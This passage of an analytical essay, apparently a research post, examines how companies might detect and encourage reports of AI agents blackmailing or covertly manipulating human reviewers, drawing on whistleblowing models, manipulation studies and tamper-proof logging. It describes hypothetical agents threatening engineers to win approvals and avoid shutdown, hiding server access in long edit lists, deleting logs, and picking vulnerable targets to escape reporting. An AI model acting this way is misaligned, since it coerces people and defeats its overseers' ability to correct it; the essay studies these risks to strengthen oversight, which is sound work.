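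The penalty can also affect how much a report reveals. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a powerful person, such as a manager, who could abuse several subordinates. Each subordinate knows only whether he abused her, and nobody can prove whether abuse occurred. Subordinates prefer to tell the truth, but some bear him a grudge. A judge convicts him if the probability that he abused anyone exceeds a fixed threshold. If he isn't convicted, he retaliates against anyone who accused him.

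Suppose there are two subordinates and it takes two accusations to convict.

1. When the punishment is severe, the manager abuses at most one of them, because a second victim would make a second accusation much more likely.
2. The victim can work this out. She expects the other subordinate to stay silent, so her own accusation will probably fail and bring retaliation. This discourages her from accusing him.
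3. A subordinate whom he has not abused thinks it more likely than before that he abused the other one. She expects an accusation from that side, which makes it safer for her to act on a grudge.
4. True accusations become less likely and false ones more likely, so an accusation says less about whether he is guilty.

As the punishment grows without limit relative to the benefit of the crime, the accusations become almost uninformative, and the probability that the potential offender commits a crime rises towards the judge's threshold for conviction. If that threshold is 80 per cent and two accusations barely change the judge's estimate of his guilt, she can convict only if she already thought him about 80 per cent likely to be guilty. If crime were less likely than that, she would never convict, and he would have no reason not to commit one.

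With only one potential accuser, severe punishment instead makes her accusation more informative and abuse rarer, because she has nobody to coordinate with. Severe punishment is therefore harmful in this model only when accusers depend on each other.

One remedy is to reduce the punishment until a single accusation can be enough to convict, though a manager who does commit abuse then has more victims. Another is to limit how many subordinates each manager has power over. The judge could also assess each alleged crime separately, instead of asking whether the manager is guilty of anything. This restores the value of the accusations, but it can convict some people who are less likely to be guilty than others it acquits. Paying a subordinate who is the only one to accuse the manager would offset the retaliation, but it costs money and invites collusion. Funding the payments by fining subordinates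 who stay silent doesn't help much, because the fines give them a new reason to accuse the manager whenever they expect others to do so.

If the engineer's company waits for a second complaint before it acts, an agent acting to avoid shutdown has an incentive to threaten only one reviewer, and the engineer has reason to expect that nobody will back her up. The company can avoid this by investigating every complaint on its own merits and starting with a modest measure, such as suspending the agent's access to her project.

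But the argument applies only if the agent chooses its targets with the penalty in mind. An agent that makes threats whenever someone blocks it will probably threaten many reviewers, and copies of the same AI model are likely to behave alike. This is closer to the situation in *Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2018), which assumes that offenders tend to repeat their crimes. A real victim then has more reason than a false accuser to expect that someone else could support her story. She is therefore more willing to speak first and encourage other victims to come forward, so an early accusation is somewhat credible even without proof.

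### Claiming coercion to excuse a mistake

The company also has to consider that the engineer may be lying. Suppose she approved a change without reading it properly and it brought down the servers. Leniency towards people who approve changes under threat encourages real victims to come forward, but it could also let her escape blame by falsely claiming that the agent had blackmailed her.

It is hard to say how common false reports would be. Lee and Suen cite estimates that put false accusations at anywhere from 1.5 to 90 per cent of reported sexual crimes, a range too wide to be of much use.

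The timing of a report is some evidence of whether it is true. In Lee and Suen's model, false accusers are more likely than real victims to wait until someone else has complained, so the public is right to trust delayed accusations less. An overseer who falsely reports coercion has a different reason to wait, since she needs an excuse only after something has gone wrong. Her report is more credible if she makes it while rejecting a change, because she has no bad approval to explain. However, people who really have given in to pressure also tend to report late, as Lonetree did, so a company that dismisses every late report will dismiss many true ones.

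### What a written record can settle

If the agent made its threat in the review system, the security team can look up the message, the time and the account that sent it, rather than rely on the engineer's honesty. Most victims of extortion, like the Mexican business owners threatened by telephone, have no such evidence. For a blunt threat, a log could raise b to nearly 1. With a recognition rate of 0.95 and a reporting rate of 0.2, raising b from 0.3 to 0.95 would increase the detection probability from about 0.06 to 0.18.

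A record of what happened doesn't always identify who did it. Wells Fargo preferred surveillance cameras to alarm buttons, but FTC staff noted that robbers can wear masks. An AI agent can likewise write from a fake account, as one did in the AISI incident.

Deniable threats are harder to prove. The log may confirm that the agent wrote that it "noticed some gaps in last month's checks", but the engineer and the security team can still disagree about what it meant. Other reviews may help. If the agent regularly mentions reviewers' past mistakes when they are about to reject its work, that pattern is more suspicious than any single message.

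The pattern still isn't proof, because a sincere warning about the consequences of a rejection would also come up mainly when a rejection was likely. Nozick's test requires knowing what the speaker would have said anyway. Nobody can rerun a conversation with a human colleague to find out, but the company can repeat one with an AI agent a hundred times and change only whose work is under review. If the agent mentions the gaps when its own change is at risk but hardly ever when a stranger's is, it is hard to defend the view that it is giving a sincere warning. The agent might behave differently if it recognized the test, so finding no difference would be weaker evidence than finding one.

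All of this assumes that the log is intact. If it is stored on one of the servers that the engineer's approval would open to the agent, giving in could let the agent delete the evidence that it had threatened her. The company can send a copy of each message to a system that the agent can't write to. It can also link the entries with a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint:

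$$h_i = H(m_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $m_i$ is the i-th message and $h_{i-1}$ is the fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing or deleting an old message alters every later fingerprint, so anyone who has kept a safe copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change. The method protects only messages that reached the log, so an empty log is weak evidence that the engineer made up the threat.

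## Is covert manipulation harder to detect?

The self-revealing argument compares threats with trickery, so it also depends on how often people notice an AI system tricking them. Three groups of researchers have recently had chatbots manipulate volunteers. None of the volunteers was an overseer, and nobody's job depended on the outcome.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and their makers benefit when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, said goodbye 1,200 times to chatbots from six of these apps. In five apps, 37 per cent of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used it.

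The researchers then tested five of the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 people. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of the tactics, and the person could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. For each tactic, the researchers read about 50 conversations in which the person had written back, and counted the negative replies. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges, or one with a neutral goodbye, and rated how likely they would be to criticize the app to others.

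| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards | Negative replies, among those who wrote back | Would criticize the app to others (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | not counted | 35 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 4.1% | 36 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 6.4% | 39 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 10.9% | 52 |
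| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 20.8% | 62 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 32.6% | 67 |

The arm-grabbing message came closest to a threat, though the chatbot couldn't have carried it out. About a third of those who answered it pushed back, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" The promise of one more thing kept people in the chat longest, and hardly anyone objected to it.

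De Freitas and colleagues write that subtle tactics like the promise of one more thing may keep people using an app without their noticing. But when they asked the readers in the later experiment directly, the readers rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. The promise of one more thing still made them no more likely to want to quit the app, criticize it or hold the company liable. They seem to have noticed the tactic but not minded it much. They judged only a two-line exchange, though, and someone in the middle of a pleasant chat may notice less.

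Subtle manipulation can go unreported even when people recognize it, because they don't think it's worth mentioning. The most coercive message made people most willing to complain, so coercive language doesn't silence people by itself. These people had nothing to lose by complaining, though, since the chatbot held no secret about them.

One participant in the first experiment posted a screenshot of the chatbot's farewell on Reddit, where others compared similar messages to toxic relationships. This discussion prompted the researchers to run the later experiment. The post therefore reached the people responsible for the chatbot, although the participant may not have meant it as a report.

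### Advice with a hidden purpose

An AI agent trying to get an approval would be more likely to give slanted advice than to beg. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people an AI adviser for three imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One adviser tried to help, another secretly tried to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third did the same using a list of psychological tactics.

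With either manipulative adviser, people switched to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of the financial decisions, compared with 28 per cent for the honest adviser (the paper's abstract gives 36 per cent). For emotional decisions, the figures were about 42 and 13 per cent. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the adviser had an ulterior motive, but some brought it up themselves:

| | Honest adviser | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
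|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned ulterior motives, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned ulterior motives, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Found the adviser helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the adviser helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

These figures are probably too low, since some participants may have become suspicious without saying so. But most participants thought the manipulative advisers were helpful, so widespread suspicion seems unlikely.

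The list of tactics didn't lead to more harmful choices, but about twice as many people in the financial group became suspicious. With roughly 39 people in each group, the difference is only about six people. If that difference holds up, an AI agent would do best to use as few tricks as possible, and the manipulation people notice would mostly be clumsy.

In a much larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In two of the three groups, the model Gemini 3 Pro tried to change participants' views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and guilt, with the first group. For the second group, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.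 The third group read information cards instead.

In the conversations about policy, 30.3 per cent of the first version's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8 per cent of the second version's. Participants hardly seemed to notice the difference. They rated the two versions about equally helpful (4.24 and 4.25 out of 5), but rated the more manipulative version slightly less balanced (3.50 against 3.70) and slightly less concerned with their interests (3.50 against 3.64). With about 1,200 people in each group, these last two gaps are probably not due to chance, so some participants may have sensed a problem. None of the survey questions was about manipulation, so the ratings don't show how many participants recognized it.

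Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. People may notice open emotional pressure and resist it. But the model may also have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, and the correlations don't show which explanation is right.

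The version told to manipulate was often no better at changing people's minds than the other version. A company that searched its agents' messages for manipulative techniques could therefore miss much of the influence that changes people's minds.

### Can outside readers do better?

The company can have someone other than the engineer check the agent's messages for manipulation. In *SELF-PERCEPT*, Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) had five students read 220 conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, whose contestants scheme to avoid being voted off. The students judged whether anyone in each conversation was being manipulative and, if so, which of 11 techniques that person was using.

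On average, 2.77 of the five readers agreed about conversations with displays of anger, 2.30 about intimidation, 1.90 about denial and 1.78 about feigned innocence. This order is roughly what we would expect if open pressure were easier to spot. But each average comes from only nine or ten conversations, and persuasion by charm or argument averaged 2.60, higher than intimidation. The paper also describes feigned innocence in one place as one of the harder techniques to identify and in another as one of the easier ones.

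Khanna and colleagues define intimidation as the use of veiled threats, so their result applies more to deniable threats than to blunt ones. The students said intimidation was hard to detect without an explicit threat because it could look like someone giving reasons. In one conversation they found difficult, a contestant asks, "Do you want to ask me that question again?", which could be a threat or mere irritation. Hearing his voice might have shown which it was, but a reader of the agent's messages has only the text.

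Software has also struggled to detect manipulation. While building a collection of manipulative film dialogues, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MentalManip*, checked 1,378 dialogues that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had flagged as manipulative, and agreed with only 464 of the flags, about a third. That model is long out of date, and newer ones presumably do better.

The language model that Akbulut and colleagues used to find manipulative techniques matched expert labels on 94.8 per cent of clear examples, but it matched ordinary people's labels on only 57.3 per cent of difficult ones. When experts labelled a few of the difficult examples, they agreed with the ordinary people no more often than chance would predict, so the lower figure may partly reflect the lack of a settled answer in such cases.

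This disagreement also affects whether a company believes a report. If the engineer complains that the agent played on her guilt, a member of the security team could read the same messages and see nothing wrong.

None of these studies tested explicit threats and subtler manipulation on the same readers. A blunt threat should be easier to find because the demand and the consequence are both explicit. When the AI reviewers tested by Smith and colleagues refused after a threat, they usually named the threat. The little evidence on veiled threats suggests that they are not clearly easier to detect than other kinds of manipulation.

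### How a large lead shrinks

The next table compares the detection probability (recognition times reporting times belief) for coercion and manipulation, using invented values:

| | Recognition (r) | Reporting (s) | Belief (b) | Detection (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.144 |
| Manipulation | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.112 |

In this example, people recognize coercion 4.5 times as often as manipulation, but the company is only about 1.3 times as likely to learn of coercion as of manipulation. The recognition rate for manipulation is within the range of suspicion rates that Sabour and colleagues found, and the reporting rate for coercion is close to that of Hive's ransomware victims. The reporting rate of 0.7 for manipulation is a guess. If the engineer spots the extra server access hidden in a long list of edits before she approves it, she has nothing to confess and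 the agent has no hold over her, so she should be fairly willing to report it.

With subscripts c for coercion and m for manipulation, the company is more likely to learn of manipulation when

$$\frac{s_m b_m}{s_c b_c} > \frac{r_c}{r_m}$$

The left side is 3.5 here and the right side is 4.5, so coercion is still slightly easier to detect. Small changes in the values would reverse the order. The next table shows how far each value would have to move, with the others held fixed, to make the two detection probabilities equal.

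| Value that changes | In the example | Equal detection at |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of coercion | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Reporting of coercion | 0.2 | about 0.16 |
| Belief in reports of coercion | 0.8 | about 0.62 |
| Recognition of manipulation | 0.2 | about 0.26 |
| Reporting of manipulation | 0.7 | 0.90 |

A deniable threat could reverse the order if overseers were less likely to recognize it or the company was less likely to believe their reports of it. Greater trust in reports of manipulation could not reverse the order alone, because D would rise only to 0.14 even if the company believed every report.

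The guess about reporting matters most. In Mexico, victims seem to report fraud about as rarely as extortion, and people who recognized the companion app's promise of one more thing as manipulative saw little reason to complain. If overseers also reported only 20 per cent of the manipulation they noticed, the probability of detecting it would fall to 0.032, and coercion would again be 4.5 times as likely to be detected. If instead threatened overseers reported coercion as often as American election officials do, about 60 per cent of the time, the probability of detecting it would be 0.43, nearly four times that for manipulation. So coercion is almost as hard to detect as manipulation only if a threat, such as blackmail, makes people much less willing to report than trickery does.

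These figures cover all attempts, including failed ones. Suppose an agent hides the server access from 100 reviewers, and 20 of them notice it and reject the change. The other 80 approve it without noticing, so they have nothing to report. The company can learn of the trick only from the 20 who noticed. Their reports are enough to expose the agent, but the company still has to work out which of its past approvals to reverse. A reviewer who gave in to a threat could tell the company which approval was coerced.

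### When the agent threatens several people

If an agent threatens n people and each of them independently reports it with probability p, the chance of at least one report is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Chance that each target reports | 1 target | 5 targets | 10 targets | 20 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

An agent can make itself less likely to be reported by choosing its victims well. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers, 20 of whom are hiding a serious mistake. Those 20 would report a threat with probability 0.05, and the others with probability of about 0.24. The average is about 0.2, so if the agent threatens five reviewers, the company might expect about a 67 per cent chance that at least one reports it. If the agent has read the logs and threatens only people with something to hide, the chance is 23 per cent. Even a carefully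 measured average reporting rate can therefore make the company look much safer than it is.

A blackmailer has a limited choice of victims because it needs to know something damaging about each of them. Manipulation doesn't require a secret, but an agent may also be able to choose vulnerable targets for it. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to harmful financial options. Such people may also be less likely to trust their own suspicions, though the researchers didn't test this.

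The formula also assumes that the targets decide independently, and colleagues often don't. Suppose there is an even chance that the staff trust the security team, and that each target reports with probability 0.4 if they do and never reports if they don't. The average probability that a target reports is still 0.2, but the chance of at least one report from five targets falls from 67 to 46 per cent. That chance can't exceed 50 per cent however many people the agent threatens, because half the time the staff don't trust the security team and nobody reports.

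Targets may also stay silent because each is waiting for someone else to speak first. Similarly, five AI reviewers that are copies of the same model may all respond to a threat in the same way, in which case they protect the company little more than one would.

With manipulation, targets may also all miss the same thing. If the agent puts the server access at the end of a long list and nobody reads that far, adding reviewers won't help. If targets recognize and report manipulation independently, having more of them further narrows the relative gap between coercion and manipulation. With the example's detection probabilities of 0.144 for coercion and 0.112 for manipulation, the company has a 54 per cent chance of learning of coercion from at least one of five targets, and a 45 per cent chance of learning of manipulation.

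### Speaking up years later

An engineer who gives in to a threat and says nothing still knows what happened. She will have less reason to keep quiet if she leaves the company or if her old log stops mattering to anyone. If she has a 10 per cent chance of coming forward in each year she has stayed silent, there is a 41 per cent chance that she will have come forward after five years and a 65 per cent chance after ten.

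By then it may be too late to undo her decision. If the company can reverse the change only during the first year, there is a 10 per cent chance that she speaks up in time. Lauwers, the captured radio operator, could later describe the warnings he had tried to send to London, but this didn't help the agents SOE had already dropped into German hands.

Late testimony can still be useful. It could lead the company to check other approvals the same agent obtained, or to warn other companies that use the same model. It is less useful if the company has since replaced the model, and an old threat is harder to confirm if the messages are gone.

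A reviewer who never noticed a trick can't report it. She may remember approving the change but has no reason to think anything was wrong with it. Someone else has to discover the trick, perhaps by checking the agent's old messages with better software than the company had at the time. A company that deletes those messages after three months therefore loses more of its evidence of manipulation than of coercion, since a threatened reviewer may still remember the threat.

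## What makes threatened people more likely to report?

If the agent can retaliate, encouraging the engineer to report by promising that the company will act on every report can backfire. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) explains why with a model of three parties: a principal who can investigate, an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who sees what the agent does. Here the principal is the company, the monitor is the engineer, and the agent can be an AI agent.

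### Why acting on every report can silence people

The three parties move in order.

1. The company commits to two rates. It investigates with probability σ₁ if the engineer complains and σ₀ if she doesn't.
2. The agent decides whether to misbehave, and tells her how severely it will retaliate if the company investigates. It can't see her report, so an investigation is its only clue.
3. The engineer sees what the agent has done and decides whether to complain.
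4. The company investigates at the rate it announced, and the agent carries out its threat if there is an investigation.

Suppose the company investigates whenever the overseer complains, and only then. An investigation would prove that she complained, so the agent can threaten her with something terrible if there is one. She stays silent, so the company never investigates and the agent never has to carry out its threat.

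If the company also investigates some cases without a complaint, the agent will sometimes have to punish her even though she obeyed. This matters because retaliation costs the agent something in the model. Let λ = σ₁/σ₀, which measures how strongly an investigation points to a complaint. Let v₁ be what she gains from an investigation she asked for and v₀ what she gains from one she didn't. She complains about a misbehaving agent as long as the retaliation r satisfies

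$$r \le \frac{\lambda v_1 - v_0}{\lambda - 1}$$

The right side falls as λ rises, so a milder threat is enough to silence her when investigations are more revealing.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel plot an example in which the agent gains 5 by misbehaving, loses 10 if the company investigates, and loses 20 for each unit of retaliation, while v₁ is 4 and v₀ is 1. Silencing the engineer is then worthwhile for the agent only if λ is above about 9.7. The company's best policy is to investigate half of all complaints and about 5 per cent of the cases without one. If it investigated every complaint, it would need to double its random investigations to keep the same ratio, which is why it should ignore half of the complaints even though that looks negligent.

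The remedy depends on the agent having something to lose by retaliating. Otherwise, it would silence her whenever a complaint made an investigation even slightly more likely. Sending an email takes an AI agent almost no effort, but once it has sent the log, it can no longer use it to threaten her, and it may have given the company evidence against it. This gives the agent a reason to hold back if it expects to need her again, but an agent that the company is about to shut down has much less to lose.

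Little real-world evidence supports the model. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mention the British panel that reviews company accounts, which until 2004 investigated only when someone complained. It then began to examine a number of firms every year whether or not anyone had complained, and complaints rose from about 4 a year to about 50. They call this a suggestive anecdote, since other explanations are possible.

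They also prove that a single complaint rate is compatible with any level of misbehaviour, so a company can't infer the level of misbehaviour from silence alone. It can learn more by raising both investigation rates in the same proportion, which leaves λ unchanged. If the share of reviewers who complain then changes by 10 percentage points, at least 10 per cent of the agents must have stopped misbehaving.

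### How well can randomness hide one person?

In the numerical example, an investigation is still almost ten times as likely after a complaint as without one. The policy protects the engineer by making threats less worthwhile, but it does little to hide whether she complained. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, set a stricter standard for an auditor who receives confidential reports and repeatedly chooses which organization or team to audit. For anyone watching those choices, the probability of detecting a given report should exceed the probability of a false alarm by at most δ. With δ = 0.1, an employer who initially thinks the engineer is equally likely to have reported or not can guess correctly at most 55 per cent of the time.

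The simplest method is to audit the most-reported target on some occasions and a random one on others. Richter and Kusner prove that this is nearly useless at a fixed level of privacy. With ten possible targets and δ = 0.1, it selects the most-reported one at most 20 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Their method adds random noise to a running count of reports and audits the target with the highest noisy count. It becomes accurate once one target has enough more reports than the others.

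The guarantee implies that adding one report changes the chance of any particular audit by at most δ, which is ten percentage points here. If nobody can tell from the company's actions whether the engineer complained, her complaint can't have affected those actions much.

### An experiment in a garment factory

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a related idea on real employees. They surveyed 2,245 workers by telephone at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, and analysed 2,143 of the interviews after excluding, among others, those by an interviewer who hadn't followed the procedure. Workers said whether their line supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually in the past year. Threats included a supervisor telling a worker he would harm them if they didn't meet his demands, which is coercion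 in the ordinary sense.

Some workers answered directly. The others answered under a method the researchers call hard garbling. The system recorded every "yes" as a "yes", but it also recorded a preset fifth of the answers as "yes" whatever the worker said. The interviewer explained this beforehand. If a supervisor saw a complaint next to a worker's name, the worker could say the system had put it there.

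| | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

Garbling raised reporting by roughly 4.5 percentage points in each category. The relative increase was much smaller for threats, mainly because more workers were already willing to mention them. Chatting with workers beforehand to build trust had no clear effect, and neither did leaving out questions about their team and supervisor.

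An older technique asks respondents to garble their own answers, for example by rolling a die and saying "yes" on a one or a two. Frightened people can ignore the die and say "no", and if enough of them do, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. In laboratory experiments reported in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019), hard garbling produced better information than direct questions. The older technique worked much better than the paper's theory had predicted. False accusations caused a small but persistent bias.

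False or confused answers could also explain part of the increase in Bangladesh. Nearly 9 per cent of the workers in the garbling group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted all these workers' answers as "no", the increases shrank only to between 3.6 and 3.8 points. Workers may also have responded to the interviewer's assurance that it was "safe to report an issue" rather than to the garbling itself, which is harder to rule out. The groups did not differ on a sensitive question that everyone answered directly, which is evidence against this explanation but not conclusive.

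In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) describe a larger trial that should help. They planned to interview 5,377 workers, with closely matched assurances for every group and garbling rates of 1 and 20 per cent. They also report replicating the main result in a separate community survey and a pilot. If a 1 per cent rate works as well as 20 per cent, workers may value even slight deniability, or they may not be thinking much about the probabilities.

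### Recovering the true rate

The company can remove the false complaints from the total because it knows how many to expect. Let π now stand for the share of people who meant to say "yes", g for the share of "no" answers that the system switches, and y for the share of recorded complaints. The recorded complaints consist of the real ones and the switched ones:

$$y = \pi + (1-\pi)g \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{y-g}{1-g}$$

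For example, if g is 0.2 and the system records complaints from 24.6 per cent of workers, the true share is (0.246 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 5.7 per cent. That was the estimate for physical harassment. The estimate for threatening behaviour was 13.5 per cent.

These estimates also suggest that threatened workers report to their employer less often than direct interviews imply. Among workers who admitted in a direct interview that their supervisor had threatened them, 43 per cent said they had used one of the factory's internal channels. The threatened workers who had used a channel made up 3.7 per cent of all workers asked directly. Dividing this by the 13.5 per cent who disclosed threats under garbling gives a reporting rate of about 27 per cent. The gap between the two rates suggests how large the survey bias described earlier can be.

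### One engineer and one decision

Hard garbling helps a company estimate how many complaints are real in total. Suppose a company asks 1,000 reviewers whether an AI agent has threatened them, and ten say yes. If the system changes 20 per cent of the "no" answers to "yes", it records about 208 complaints, and each has only about a 5 per cent chance of being real. The company can learn that it has a problem, but it can't punish anyone on that evidence. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), written by the researchers, suggests training or a closer yearly review for managers named in garbled complaints, and further investigation before any dismissal.

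With AI agents, a further investigation can be quick. At ten minutes per complaint, the company could check all 208 in about 35 hours. But if the engineer is one of the ten, the security team will find the threat and, with it, the skipped checks. Garbling hides that she complained but not what the agent knows about her, so it helps more with fear of retaliation than with shame.

Her protection also depends on whether the number of automatic complaints is fixed. Suppose the company has only 20 reviewers, and the system has chosen exactly four of them in advance to count as complaints. If it records five, somebody has really complained. The company doesn't know who, but an agent that threatened only one reviewer can work it out if it sees the total. The company could instead let the system switch each "no" to a complaint independently at random, so that the number of automatic complaints varies.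 Five complaints would then not prove to the agent or the company that anyone had really complained.

An overseer who needs help with a decision this afternoon therefore has to give up most of her deniability, because whoever helps her needs to know that she is the one being threatened, which agent is responsible and what it has demanded.

### Amnesty for what the report reveals

If the engineer is afraid of what her own report will reveal, the company can promise not to punish her for it. Suppose that, in the earlier example, an amnesty reduces the cost of confiding from 30 to 5, and the harm she suffers if her manager sees the log from 100 to 40. Her expected loss from each choice then depends a lot on whether she has to report the agent to qualify:

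| | Approve silently | Reject silently | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No amnesty | **60** | 70 | 80 |
| Amnesty for everyone | 60 | 28 | **25** |
| Amnesty only for people who report | 60 | 70 | **25** |

A general amnesty takes away most of the agent's leverage, but it makes silent refusal almost as attractive as reporting, so the company may still never hear about the agent. If only people who report qualify, reporting is far better for them than silently refusing or silently complying. This version also gives reviewers less reason to skip checks, since they can't count on receiving a threat that they could report in exchange for amnesty. But it makes false claims of coercion more tempting.

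American aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots can send confidential safety reports to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Pilots use the system heavily, which suggests that they value the protection, but there is no comparable group of pilots without it to compare them with. The waiver also excludes deliberate violations, so one like it might not protect the engineer, who may well have skipped the checks on purpose.

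People who took part in wrongdoing sometimes report it. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), Beri and Baker found that between 20 and 33 per cent of the whistleblowers they studied had been complicit. Their sample contains only well-known people whose disclosures succeeded, so it can't show how many others stayed silent or whether an amnesty would have persuaded them to report. At least 57 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats.

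Beri and Baker also recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting fine, as American financial regulators do. This would do little for the engineer, because a threat from an AI agent may not lead to a fine.

### Holding reports until a second one arrives

An information escrow is a service that stores a complaint and passes it on only when someone else complains about the same person. It is meant for victims who would speak up if they weren't the only ones. The drawback is that if nobody else complains, the service never passes the complaint on.

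Suppose each target would report directly with probability 0.2, but would be twice as willing to use an escrow that waits for a second complaint. If they decide independently, the company's chance of hearing about the agent is:

| Targets | Direct reporting | Escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 16% |
| 5 | 67% | 66% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% |

Even if twice as many people would use the escrow as would report directly, it only matches direct reporting once there are about five targets. If an agent carefully picks one vulnerable reviewer, and she uses the escrow instead of reporting directly, having it is worse than not having it.

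Boudreau and colleagues think escrows would rarely have helped in the Bangladeshi factories. Among teams where at least one worker reported threats, only 17 per cent had a second worker who did, and for sexual harassment it was 8 per cent. But this calculation was based on interviews with about seven workers per team, and teams averaged 53 members. Other victims may not have been interviewed, so an escrow open to the whole team could have found more matches.

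An escrow for AI threats could also work across companies. If many companies use the same model and it threatens reviewers at several of them, the escrow could match complaints that are isolated within each company. But the engineer's own company still needs to know about the agent immediately, so she would be better off reporting it directly and letting her company share the details.

### Making silence a violation

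Some institutions require people to report. In the United States, Security Executive Agent Directive 3 requires people with security clearances to report, among other things, attempts to get classified information from them by blackmail or coercion. Under Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024, businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million must tell the government within 72 hours of making a ransomware payment.

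The American duty to report applies to the attempt, so it covers people who refuse. The Australian duty applies to payments, so a company that restores its files from a backup and pays nothing doesn't have to report under this rule. A rule like Australia's for overseers would require them to report when they gave in to a threat, but not when they refused. There doesn't seem to be good public evidence on how much either rule has raised reporting.

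A duty to report, backed by a penalty, works only if the institution can discover when someone stays silent. In the engineer's original calculation, approving silently is better than reporting by 20. If the company has a 10 per cent chance of finding out that she hid a threat, the penalty must exceed 200 to change her mind, which is twice the harm she fears from the log. A heavy penalty also gives the agent another secret to use against her, although an amnesty for late reports would reduce this problem.

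A duty to report may help in a way that the sum leaves out. A reviewer who has to report every mention of her past mistakes doesn't need to decide whether a message was really a threat, and she doesn't look paranoid for passing it on. This would be most useful against deniable threats.

### Would AI whistleblower laws cover her?

Governments have begun to set up protected reporting channels for people who work on AI. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), existing whistleblower protections tend to apply when someone reports on an appropriate topic and follows the established procedure. A threat from an AI system fits poorly into the topics that the newer laws cover.

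California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most powerful models. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel.

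The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be extortion if a person did it. But the model must risk contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A threat to send the engineer's log to her manager would normally fall far short of that threshold. These provisions also don't cover her if she works for an ordinary software company that only uses an AI agent.

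EU law covers a wider range of employees. As Richter and Kusner explain, the Whistleblower Protection Directive requires confidential channels and protection from retaliation, and the AI Act extends these requirements to reports of violations of the act. Employers with at least 50 workers generally need an internal channel. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office also opened an online tool for anonymous reports about companies that provide general-purpose AI models.

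A threat by an AI system isn't automatically an infringement by anyone. The AI Act bans certain harmful systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. An engineer who is openly threatened still understands her choice, so the ban seems to fit trickery better than coercion. The threat could still be evidence of another breach, for instance if the developer of a very capable model had failed to assess and reduce a serious risk. The engineer would have to make that connection herself or find a lawyer to do it.

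Even where these laws apply, they mainly restrain her employer. They can stop the company from dismissing her for reporting the agent, but they don't stop the agent from sending the log or excuse the skipped checks. For most overseers, the company's own rules matter most. The company could list threats from AI agents as something reviewers should report, without asking them to show that anyone has broken the law.
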